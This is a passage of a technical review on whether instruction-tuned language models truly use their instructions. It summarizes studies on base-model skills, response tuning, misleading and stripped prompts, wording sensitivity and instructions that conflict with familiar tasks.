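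GSM8K is the clearest case of a skill the model had before instruction tuning. Without examples, the base model scored 0.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among the options, so it was evidently not answering in the required form. With solved examples, it scored 58.2%, more than the tuned model's 51.0%. With examples from SampleGen, it scored 52.0%.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant rank correlation between the scores of tuned models and those of base models given solved examples. For Llama-2 13B, the correlation calculated from their published scores is about 0.68 across all 21 tests. On the 15 tests scored by accuracy, it is about 0.67 after subtracting chance accuracy, so the correlation is not due only to some tasks being easier to guess. They conclude that pretraining data imposes "a limiting boundary" on what a tuned model can solve.

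#### Why the correlation does not prove a ceiling

A rank correlation depends on the order of the scores, not their level. If tuning added 20 points to every task, the correlation would be perfect even though the base model's score was not a ceiling. Some tasks are also harder for almost any model, which would produce a correlation even between two models that had learned in different ways.

The best evidence against such a ceiling comes from the same paper, in which Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned four more versions of Llama-2 13B to see how the choice of training tasks affects NLI. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI is ordinary NLI.

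| Training | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Text-generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| All task types except NLI | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus the other NLI dataset | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| All task types except NLI, plus the tested dataset | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| No tuning, solved examples in the prompt | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Chance | 50 | 33 |

Scores rose as the training tasks became more similar to the test tasks, though the trend was not statistically significant with so few test tasks. The second row amounts to a small repeat of the FLAN experiment, with NLI withheld. That model beat the base model given solved examples by 15 points on QNLI and 10 on MNLI. On QNLI, the base model was close to guessing even with solved examples. So tuning on other task types can bring out an ability that solved examples do not, and a base model's few-shot score is not an upper limit on its performance after tuning.

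Pretraining might still set a higher limit. Testing this would require models whose pretraining data are known to lack a skill, and Llama-2's data are not public. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely on earlier work for this step of their argument, including the finding that tuned models struggle with unusual variants of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9. The gain on QNLI could also come from reading comprehension tasks, which stayed in the tuning data and involve much the same judgement.

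The researchers made the SocialIQA prompt more convoluted in six steps to look for differences between base and tuned models. They interpret the results as further evidence that the two behave alike, but the scores only partly support this. The base model's score with examples fell from 63.7% to 52.3% at the first step, while the FLAN-tuned model's score stayed at about 61% through the first two steps and was still 52.8% after the sixth. Tuning had made the model less sensitive to wording, as the stated-aim account would predict. With the prompt in Scottish Gaelic, every model scored close to chance.

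The results for Mistral are difficult to use because the FLAN-tuned version tended to print all the answer options with a check-mark emoji beside its choice, which kept the automatic scoring from working. Bigoulaeva and colleagues left this model out of their comparison of practised, related and outside tasks.

### Following instructions after very little tuning

If the skills are already present, a little tuning should bring them out. In experiments by He and colleagues, most of the improvement on Super-NaturalInstructions came within 160 examples. The best-known result of this kind is LIMA (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which achieved strong results with about 1,000 carefully chosen instruction-response pairs. Hewitt and colleagues observe that this strongly suggested the tuning data need not cover every type of instruction.

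Hewitt and colleagues then kept the 1,030 LIMA responses but replaced each instruction with an empty string, so that training gave no information about which response belongs to which request. They call this response tuning. In a second experiment, they kept the instructions but trained on a single narrow task. The table shows how often each model beat the same base model tuned on the full LIMA data. A language model judged the answers on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

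| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems, each requested by title | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning came close to ordinary instruction tuning. Fewer than 10% of the responses began by restating the instruction, which could have revealed it to the model, and removing the restatements left OLMo at 43.3%. OLMo also matters because its developers did not intentionally include any instruction-tuning data in pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta can rule that out for Llama-2.

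The explanation that Hewitt and colleagues propose is that a base model already connects instructions with suitable responses but gives all such responses too little probability to write them. They tested whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction),

where response′ is a good answer to some other, randomly chosen instruction. The inequality held 80.4% of the time for the untuned Llama-2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning did not improve this ability at all. It is a rather undemanding ability, though. A text about tiramisu is more probable after a request that mentions tiramisu, whether the model treats the request as something to fulfil or just as a clue to the topic.

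The single-task results are more surprising, because poems are a poor template for most answers. A model tuned only on poetry still wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. How closely a model's answers followed the form of its training data depended on the request. The maths-tuned model used the notation of its training data for requests that closely resembled maths problems. Most of its other answers were only slightly affected, for example by ending in four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions do. The exception was the chess-tuned model, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

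To see how simple the necessary change could be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and multiplied their effect into the base model's next-word probabilities:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x),

where *x* is the text so far and *w* a possible next word. The first rule makes ending the response more likely as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers 15 words by fixed amounts, for example lowering "I" and "We", with which the base model often started a refusal. The third penalizes words that the response already contains. None of the rules refers to the instruction, yet Llama-2 with all three won 24.4% of the time, and removing any one cut this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

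A win rate of 24% is far from equal quality, and of the three answers the paper prints from the rule-based model, only the one on how to play kickball is really good. The results also seem to conflict with FLAN's ablation, in which training without instructions lowered the average by 18 points. Differences between the tests could explain this. AlpacaEval consists of everyday requests, which appear in many forms in a base model's training data, while FLAN's benchmarks require the model to perform a particular task and often to answer with a particular label. The base models also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

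### Skills that tuning can damage

Tuning can also make existing skills harder to use. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. It used KL divergence (zero means no change) to measure how far each method moved the model's next-token probabilities from the base model's. For Llama-2 7B with LoRA, the shift was about 0.5 in the first 5% of each sentence and below 0.2 in the rest. Full tuning caused larger shifts throughout, about 1.1 at the start and 0.6 to 0.7 afterwards.

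LoRA thus mostly taught the model how to begin its responses, and the rest came from the base model's knowledge. GPT-4's ratings of LoRA models did not differ significantly when the models were trained on 52 or 326 times as much data. A LoRA model tuned on 1,000 items also beat a fully tuned one with 326,000 on factuality and helpfulness. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning on open-source data does not add knowledge or skills, and that full tuning degrades them. They tested only single-turn chat, so their results are weak evidence about tuning aimed at a particular skill.

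When asked what causes the northern lights, a fully tuned model explained where and when to see them. Ghosh and colleagues trace this answer to an item in the tuning data that asks for the best place in Europe to view the lights, which looks very much like the reuse of a nearby task. About 72% of the phrases that human experts marked as false or unhelpful also appeared somewhere in the tuning data, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the good phrases appeared there too.

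Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether instruction tuning prepares a model to learn new tasks through further training. They tuned T5-Large on 619 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and withheld 93 tasks from 11 other categories. They then fine-tuned both the tuned and untuned models on up to 40 items from each withheld task. The untuned model learned these tasks faster and reached higher scores. But instruction tuning had improved the model's ability to do withheld tasks from solved examples in the prompt.

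So the tuned model was better at using a prompt and worse at learning, but the two abilities were related. Across the withheld tasks, its loss after fine-tuning on five items had a rank correlation of 0.936 with its loss when the prompt included solved examples. Differences in difficulty between tasks could account for much of that correlation. A second comparison is more informative because it follows each task through a change in the training. When Mueller and colleagues reduced the limit on items per training task from 5,000 to 50, the resulting changes in the two losses had a correlation of 0.705.

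The damage was greatest during the first 50,000 training steps, when fine-tuning performance fell while performance from solved examples rose. After that, both improved. Mueller and colleagues also added one step of training on web text from T5's original pretraining data for every three steps of instruction tuning. This reduced the damage and raised scores from solved examples on the withheld tasks, although the web text contained no new instructions or labels. The mixed model trained for more steps in total, but the result suggests that success on withheld tasks depends partly on preserving what the model learned in pretraining. The experiments used one small family of models and prompts with solved examples, so it is unknown whether the same holds for written instructions alone.

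### What the two accounts can make of an existing skill

The stated-aim account does not require the skill to be new. A person who already knows how to translate still has to understand a request for a translation, and a model could likewise learn to judge from an instruction which of its skills to use. Response tuning is some evidence against the idea that instruction tuning teaches this judgement, because a model trained without any instructions did almost as well as one trained with them. The account fits this result only if the base model could already make the judgement and just needed to start answering instead of continuing the text.

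The nearby-task account can also explain these results if tasks in the pretraining data count as practice. But nearly every request resembles something on the web, so the account would then rule out almost nothing. It is easier to test if it covers only the tuning data. The northern lights answer and the maths notation fit that version well, but a poetry-tuned model's sensible answer about state names does not, because nothing in its tuning data resembles the request.

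A skill learned before instruction tuning can explain how a model is able to do a withheld task, but not how it selects that skill over another. In an ordinary natural language inference (NLI) prompt, a model could select the right skill from the instruction, or from the two sentences and the answer labels alone.

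## Experiments with altered, misleading or missing instructions

Researchers can test whether a model uses an instruction by keeping the test items fixed and changing what the instruction asks for, or deleting it. If the score stays the same when the instruction describes a different task, the model must have inferred the task from something else, such as the input or the answer labels. Changing the instruction only at test time shows what an already tuned model relies on, while tuning a new model on altered instructions shows what a model needs in order to improve.

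### Misleading and irrelevant NLI prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompt patterns for NLI, which every version of T0 had withheld. The patterns belong to five groups:

- proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the hypothesis
- instructions for a related task, such as asking whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise
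- instructions for an unrelated task, such as asking whether the premise is sports news
- an irrelevant sentence between premise and hypothesis, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes
- premise and hypothesis with no added text

The models answered yes or no, and Webson and Pavlick graded every answer as a response to the NLI question, whatever the instruction was. The table shows where a model scored significantly higher on RTE with proper instructions than with each other group of instructions.

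| Model | Labelled examples | Related task | Unrelated task | Irrelevant sentence | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0, 11 billion | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| T0, 3 billion | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0, 11 billion | 16 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
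| GPT-3, 175 billion | 16 | no | no | no | yes |

The last four rows are few-shot results, but only GPT-3 had the examples in its prompt. The other models were trained on them, which changed their parameters. With examples, no model did significantly better with a proper instruction than with an irrelevant sentence. This is the study's best-known finding, but it is weak evidence about whether models use instructions, because the labelled examples also teach the task. Without examples, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any of the four alternatives. After training on 16 examples, it no longer did significantly better with them than with irrelevant sentences or instructions for an unrelated task.

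The zero-shot results are more relevant to instruction tuning, and they are mixed. All the models without instruction tuning scored close to chance, so only the T0 models could show an effect of the prompt. The smallest T0 model did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones, while the one tuned on the most datasets was sensitive to every change. With only five to ten patterns in each group, the tests could have missed small differences.

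Even T0++ did suspiciously well with some bad prompts. It scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same score as with one of the proper instructions. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would always have answered yes and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% when the only added text was a complaint about inflections in English.

Webson and Pavlick also varied the words that stood for the two labels. When models were trained on a few examples, the choice of these words mattered much more than the instruction. T0 learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". This is limited evidence against the stated-aim account, because the proper instruction did not mention that "cat" meant yes, and even a model that understood it perfectly would have had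 to learn that code from the examples. But T0 also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", which need no code, so it depended heavily on the familiar "yes" and "no".

### People given the same prompts

The 2021 study assumed that a person who followed instructions would do badly at NLI when the prompt was irrelevant or misleading. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this on crowdworkers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). They collected 597 responses and discarded 93 from people who finished implausibly fast. Only each person's first item counted toward the main result, so nobody could work out the task from earlier items.

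The researchers also improved the misleading prompts by choosing items on which NLI and the task in the instruction had opposite answers. In one item, the premise is that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the question is whether the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck" has many similar words to the premise. The answer is yes, while the NLI answer is no.

The assumption was wrong for irrelevant prompts. When the prompt was the complaint about inflections, people gave the NLI answer 79% of the time, compared with 83% for both T0++ and Flan-T5 (a T5 model tuned on the Flan 2022 collection), 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People, too, apparently infer NLI from a passage followed by a statement and a choice of yes or no, so the models' success with irrelevant prompts isn't evidence that they treat instructions differently from people.

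With misleading prompts, people did what the instruction asked, so their answers scored low when graded as NLI. T0++ and Flan-T5 often did NLI anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern but varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Flan-T5 had been trained on NLI and might have been relying on that training. T0++ had not, so its answers probably came from a procedure learned for a related task, perhaps answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The nearby-task account predicts this result, so T0++'s success with a proper NLI instruction is poor evidence that it understood the instruction.

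Scores for single prompts can be hard to interpret. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, T0++ and GPT-4 gave the NLI answer on all five items, and people gave it on none. But the NLI answer was yes on all five, so a model that always said yes would have got the same score. Other prompts used items where the NLI answer was always no, so the average over the ten misleading prompts is more reliable than the score for any one of them. Still, the average covers only 50 items, all of which set NLI against another task, and models may default to NLI more readily than to other tasks.

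In a small pilot relevant to the few-shot results, Webson and colleagues gave each student 32 items with the same instruction and told some students the NLI answer after each item. One student, who was asked to judge paraphrases but marked on NLI, soon switched to NLI and noted afterwards that a correct "paraphrase" did not have to cover everything in the passage. People also give up an instruction when the feedback contradicts it, so similar behaviour in models trained on labelled examples is not a sign that they can't follow instructions. However, of two students asked about grammar, only one worked out the real task, while the other remained confused.

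### Tuning on stripped definitions and wrong examples

The experiments above changed the prompts given to a finished model, but Kung and Peng changed the instructions used for tuning. They wanted to find out which parts of the instructions were responsible for the gain on withheld tasks. They used Super-NaturalInstructions and a T5 with 770 million parameters. In the stripped version, they reduced the definition of a classification task to its labels, for example "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require free text, they deleted the definition. They tested each model with the kind of definition it was trained on.

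The model tuned on stripped definitions did almost as well as the one tuned on full definitions, on both classification and free-text tasks, with anywhere from 10 to 800 training items per task. But every prompt for both models also included two solved examples, which provided information about the task even without the full definition. The result therefore shows only that full definitions add little to two examples for a model of this size.

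Kung and Peng then kept the definitions and gave the model one solved example whose answer was wrong but still showed the right format. Tuning with wrong examples worked about as well as tuning with correct ones with up to 50 items per task, and slightly worse with 200 or more. They tested all the models with correct examples.

Every model's score fell when the test prompts contained wrong examples. Most of the loss came from tasks such as completing "soda : can. water : ?" with "bottle", where the example shows how the two words are related. So the tuned models used the content of an example at test time, even though they could learn nearly as much from tuning on wrong examples as on correct ones.

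### Learning the form of the answer

If tuning works without proper definitions or correct examples, much of the gain may come from learning the form of the answer, as Kung and Peng suggest. On classification tasks, only 27% of the untuned model's answers were among the allowed labels, compared with 97% after tuning on a single item from each training task. Exact match rose from 12.78% to 43%, close to the 42.6% that a program scores by picking allowed labels at random.

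The exact-match score is the product of two quantities:

exact match = (share of answers that are allowed labels) × (accuracy among those answers).

Among allowed answers, the untuned model's accuracy was about 47% (12.78% divided by 27%), and the lightly tuned model's was about 44% (43% divided by 97%). By this calculation, tuning raised the score only by making the model give allowed labels more often, and the model was no better at choosing between them than before. The comparison is rough, since the untuned model may have produced allowed labels mostly on the easier tasks.

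With more tuning, on 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, about nine points above the program that guessed at random. Learning the answer format can therefore explain most, but not all, of the classification gain over an untuned T5, and nearly all of it after very light tuning.

Output format also distorts comparisons between tuned models. T0 scored only 32.3 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, far behind Tk-Instruct. Kung and Peng found that barely 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks were allowed labels, and that its exact-match score of 34.03% was below that of random guessing. When they restricted its output to the label set, its score rose to 51.31%. The same restriction raised the score of a lightly tuned Tk-Instruct with 770 million parameters only from 44.29% to 47.12%, which put T0 ahead on classification. T0 remained well behind on free-text tasks, with a ROUGE-L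 of 27.36 to Tk-Instruct's 42.16.

They also tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Alpaca. Alpaca had been tuned on a broad set of machine-written instructions. Each prompt included one solved example.

| Model | Definitions in tuning | Definitions in test | Classification (exact match) | Free text (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | not tuned | full | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA | full | full | 59.19 | 48.80 |
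| LLaMA | stripped | stripped | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca | its own instructions | full | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca | its own instructions | stripped | 41.66 | 34.80 |

LLaMA tuned on stripped definitions kept about 95% of the classification gain and 91% of the gain on free text. Alpaca was not tuned further in these two tests. Without definitions, it lost 9.6 points on free text, so it had evidently been using them. It lost only 3.42 points on classification, but its score with full definitions was already close to random guessing and could not fall much further.

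### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, ran a more detailed version of the same experiment. They labelled the content of every definition in the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions by its function, such as describing the input, naming the action, listing the labels or explaining what the labels mean. Then they removed one kind of content at a time and retrained the model. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on 76 tasks they withheld from training. Every prompt included two solved examples.

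| Definition in tuning and test | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion | 3 billion, classification | 3 billion, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.55 | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| No secondary details | 48.04 | 52.16 | 66.70 | 40.60 |
| No description of the input | 50.01 | 51.61 | 64.94 | 41.92 |
| No label lists or label meanings | 43.58 | 43.85 | 55.30 | 35.53 |
| Full, in shuffled word order | 45.25 | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
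| Task category, domain, reasoning type and labels | 46.79 | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |
| None | 43.56 | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Guessing a label or copying the input | 39.22 | 39.22 | 53.36 | 28.94 |

Removing the definition lowered the smaller T5's score by four points and the larger one's by more than nine. Kung and Peng's T5 was the same size as the smaller one, which may partly explain why they found so little effect. Size can't be the only reason, because their much larger LLaMA lost only about three points. The studies also used different test tasks, and Kung and Peng kept the label list.

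Information about labels was by far the most important part of the definitions. Without it, the larger T5 did no better than with no definition. Yin and colleagues then separated tasks whose labels had appeared in training from tasks whose labels were new. For new labels, removing the list of labels lowered scores by 15.85 points, and removing the explanations of what the labels meant lowered them by 6.09. For familiar labels, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered scores by 13.21 points.

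The figure for familiar labels is hard to explain if the model had learned only the form of the answer. The model could already write "yes" or "no" but still needed the text defining "yes" for that task. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that tuned models use the meaning of a definition, though it would also fit a version of the nearby-task account in which the model uses a label's explanation to select a practised procedure.

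A short form listing the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels worked about as well as the full definition. The 76 tasks came from the training collection rather than the withheld test types, so the model may have been trained on other tasks with the same category name. If so, the form could have worked by identifying a familiar kind of task. Shuffling the words of the definition preserved nearly half of its benefit for the larger T5, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from individual words, such as label names, and some from word order.

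Yin and colleagues conclude that input descriptions and extra details hardly matter, but this may not hold for bigger models. The smaller T5 did slightly better without them, while the larger one lost four to six points on classification when either was removed.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on full definitions and shortened the definitions only at test time. A program removed phrases one at a time, restoring any whose removal lowered the score on 100 labelled items. For the larger T5, the program kept only 41% of the words, and the model's score on new items rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The program often removed the task's main verb.

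This shows that much of a definition is dispensable, but not that the model ignores it. The two solved examples repeated some of the deleted information, and a person could also manage with a shorter text. The program also used labelled items from the test task to find a wording that worked, so the higher score partly reflects a search for a better prompt. Still, a reader who relied on the definition to learn the task would be unlikely to do better after the verb was deleted.

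Yin and colleagues also tried to make definitions easier to use by rewriting each one as three fields (input, action and output) and adding a training stage in which the model produced those fields from solved examples. On the 119 official test tasks, these changes raised the smaller T5's score from 47.50 to 51.46 and the larger one's from 54.08 to 56.12. The models, especially the smaller one, had apparently not been using all the useful information in the human-written definitions.

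### Three claims about definitions

These experiments provide different evidence for each of three claims. The claims are easily conflated into a single conclusion, that instruction-tuned models do not use instructions.

Kung and Peng's training experiments support the claim that a model can get most of the gain from tuning without full definitions when prompts contain solved examples. The claim does not hold when prompts contain only a definition. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model trained only on examples scored half as high on such prompts as a model trained on definitions. FLAN also lost much of its gain when its training data had no instructions.

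A stronger claim is that a model tuned on full definitions ignores them. Training a second model on stripped definitions can't test this, because the second model may do as well even if the first uses the full definitions. The test has to change the definition given to a model that was trained with it or with ordinary instructions. Alpaca's loss on free text is evidence against the claim. T0++'s answers to misleading prompts support it for NLI, although T0++ was sensitive to the prompts on average.

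The third claim is that classification scores may be unable to show whether a model uses definitions. This is true when a model scores close to random guessing, as Alpaca did, because removing the definition can hardly lower the score. It is also true when the input and labels suggest the task by themselves, as in NLI. But it isn't true of all classification tests. In Yin and colleagues' study, the larger T5 scored 17 points above guessing with full definitions and only two points above it with no definitions.

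### Unfamiliar wordings of a correct instruction

Sun and colleagues studied instructions that described the task correctly but in new wording. They recruited 36 graduate students, who wrote 319 instructions for MMLU and a selection of BIG-bench tasks. The researchers compared these with wordings of the same general kind from the models' tuning data, such as other ways to introduce a multiple-choice question.

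The new wordings lowered the average score of all five models tested. The paper's introduction reports a drop of 6.9 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XXL. Its detailed results show that model dropping only 2.2 points, from 61.4 to 59.2, and the other four dropping 2.8 to 5.6. The 2.2-point figure is probably safer to use, since the paper breaks it down by task type.

The size of the effect depended on the task. On MMLU, four of the five models changed by less than a point. On tasks that required choosing among several categories, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca fell from 32.1 to 16.4. Tests on smaller versions of Flan-T5 gave no sign that the effect shrinks as models grow, at least up to 11 billion parameters.

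Sun and colleagues also measured the distance between familiar and new instructions in Flan-T5 XXL's internal representation just before the first word of the answer. The new MMLU instructions were closest to the familiar ones and reduced accuracy the least. Across the four groups of tasks, the loss grew with distance, from 0.5 points to 3.4. The nearby-task account would predict this pattern, but the relationship across individual results was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

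On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 XXL did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. Under the stated-aim account, the accurate instruction should have helped more. In one example, the task was to identify the language of a sentence, but the familiar instruction was to identify the category to which four words belong. The wrong instructions had the same answer format as the test task, so the model could infer the task from the question and options.

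As a remedy, Sun and colleagues trained the model to give the same answer to different wordings of an instruction. They froze the model and added a few trainable vectors at the start of the input, then trained these vectors to minimize

L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_KL.

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer. L_KL measures how much the model's output probabilities change when a paraphrase written by GPT-4 replaces the original instruction, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

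On the BIG-bench tasks, this reduced the gap between familiar and new wordings from 4.2 to 2.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca-7B. The vectors had almost no effect without the second term, so exposure to more wordings was not enough. Training all of the model's parameters on the paraphrases made it worse. The remedy makes a model more consistent, but this could happen either because the model understands what the wordings have in common or because it links more of them to the same practised procedure.

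### Newer models

Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, with 12 prompt patterns on six benchmarks. In their tests, ranking answers by probability and matching them too rigidly often penalized correct answers that were worded differently. They conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt patterns than researchers had believed. The large losses that Sun and colleagues measured might therefore be smaller with newer models and less rigid scoring.

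Smaller models are still sensitive to changes in wording and format. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on ARC, a set of science questions, when the questions were paraphrased. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compares tuned models with their base models when the answer options have different kinds of labels. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but reduced the differences in accuracy between label formats in only five.

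*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) also found that tuning works with degraded instructions. Researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with a quarter to all of their words shuffled, and tested it on intact benchmarks. The model tuned on fully shuffled instructions sometimes outperformed the one tuned on the originals. The paper suggests that noise makes a model attend to the core of the task instead of a particular wording. A simpler possibility is that the base model could already read instructions and mainly needed practice at answering, as the results of Hewitt and colleagues also suggest. Shuffled words still convey the topic and often the task, so shuffling is a milder change than deleting the instruction.

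Irrelevant prompts can even raise the scores of recent models. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts about topics such as rituals and personas, banning words related to the task. They tested the prompts on labelled items, had the model vary the best ones, and repeated this for three rounds. With Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.24% over seven benchmarks. The best of seven standard general-purpose prompts averaged 60.07%, and PromptWizard, which searches for task-related prompts, averaged 67.99%.

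These results do not show that the model ignored its instructions. The prompts still told it to answer the user's question, and the question itself made the task clear. They resemble the irrelevant sentences in the NLI experiments, which did not stop people from doing the task either. The standard prompts were also not chosen through such a search. It is harder to dismiss the finding that prompts about being first, which were only indirectly related to the choice, made models choose the first option more often than a direct command did.

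Answer format also still affects accuracy. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3.5 models and Mistral-7B for the same answers in four formats, including plain text and a JSON field. Changing only the format moved an untuned model's accuracy by up to 70 points on the harder part of ARC, and by 22.5 points on average across six tasks.

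Gan and colleagues then trained models on a task in one answer format and tested them in the others. In some cases, training raised accuracy by more than 40 points in the format used in training and hardly at all in the rest. A gain that disappears when the answer must go in a JSON field is unlikely to be a general improvement in judgement. These experiments tested models on the tasks they were trained on, not on withheld task types. But they show that Kung and Peng's concern applies to much newer models, and that a study of withheld types should test more than one answer format before attributing a gain to better understanding of instructions.

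## Instructions that contradict the familiar task

The bicycle example at the start showed that the stated-aim and nearby-task accounts make different predictions only when an instruction asks for something other than the usual answer. Ordinary instructions for a withheld task type don't do this, but researchers can write ones that do by keeping the input and labels fixed and changing the requested answer.

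This design also avoids having to measure how similar a withheld task is to the training tasks. A conflicting instruction works best on a task the model has practised heavily, because the instruction has to override the practised procedure. However, the test shows only whether an instruction can override a habit, not whether a model can do something it has never practised. A model could also interpret the instruction correctly and still produce the habitual answer, just as people asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green sometimes say "red".

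### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina applied this design to five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used three kinds of task, with three datasets for each. The conflicting instruction was to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, give the opposite sentiment for short texts, or give twice the correct answer to arithmetic word problems. They worded each instruction in three ways and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

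Their main measure is a failure rate. If *y* is the usual correct answer, *ŷₒ* the model's answer under the ordinary instruction and *ŷ_c* its answer under the conflicting one, then

failure rate = P(*ŷ_c* = *y* | *ŷₒ* = *y*).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right under the ordinary instruction. When the instruction asks for a wrong option, it still picks the right option on 60 of those 80 questions and on 5 of the other 20. Its failure rate counts only the questions it first got right, so it is 60/80, or 75%. A weaker model might get only 40 questions right at first, then pick the right option again on 38 of those and on 2 of the other 60. It appears more obedient because it picks the right option on only 40 questions under the conflicting instruction, compared with 65 for the first model. But its failure rate is higher, at 38/40, or 95%.

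The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over the three wordings, for six of the nine datasets. RACE-Middle, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice sets, Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews, and MAWPS and MultiArith are arithmetic sets.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Rotten Tomatoes | MAWPS | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.72 | 79.75 | 70.63 | 93.57 | 60.83 | 60.69 |
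| 2 billion | 97.97 | 92.06 | 83.64 | 84.14 | 24.21 | 21.51 |
| 4 billion | 80.74 | 36.06 | 30.80 | 36.83 | 25.23 | 19.91 |
| 9 billion | 25.09 | 20.06 | 15.73 | 49.92 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 27 billion | 4.15 | 0.53 | 1.38 | 8.63 | 5.61 | 17.73 |

The smallest models behaved as the nearby-task account predicts, and the largest mostly did what the instruction asked. Picking one of four letters at random would give a failure rate of 25%, so the 9-billion-parameter model's 25.09% on RACE-Middle is not evidence that it followed the instruction. The 27-billion-parameter model's failure rates on the multiple-choice sets are far too low to result from guessing.

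On all three multiple-choice sets, the failure rate was higher at 2 billion parameters than at 0.8 billion, but the larger model was not necessarily worse at following instructions. Some of a weak model's right answers are lucky guesses, which it is less likely to repeat when the prompt changes. On OpenBookQA, the smallest model scored 57.47% under the ordinary instruction. If it knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, about a quarter of its right answers were luck. If it then guessed again under the conflicting instruction, its failure rate would be about 81% even if it ignored that instruction completely. The same calculation gives 91% for the 2-billion-parameter model, so luck could explain much of the difference between them.

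The rise on MultiArith from 5.19% to 17.73% is harder to explain. The largest model solved about 175 of the dataset's 180 problems under the ordinary instruction and failed to double about 31 of those answers. The 9-billion-parameter model failed to double about 7 of 141. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that the largest model sometimes reverts to ordinary arithmetic. However, the failure rate for arithmetic counts only replies that repeat the original answer. If that answer is 12, a reply of 20 is not counted as a failure, although the model should have written 24. Some of the smaller models' low rates may therefore come from bad arithmetic. The 2-billion-parameter model's rate on MultiArith means very little because it solved only about 11 problems per wording.

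Averages over wordings can also hide large differences between them. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model had a mean failure rate of 57.29% with a standard deviation of 47.46. With three wordings, this means it failed on roughly 2% to 6% of items with one wording and on at least 65% with each of the other two. The model could reverse a sentiment label, but whether it did depended on the wording. Under the stated-aim account, three clear requests for the same thing should not produce such different results.

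All the models come from one family. This makes the comparison between sizes cleaner, but the size at which models begin to comply may differ in other families. For multiple choice and sentiment, the researchers compared the probabilities of the allowed answers as the first token instead of letting the models write a reply. This rules out refusals and explanations but does not show what a user would have received. They also turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

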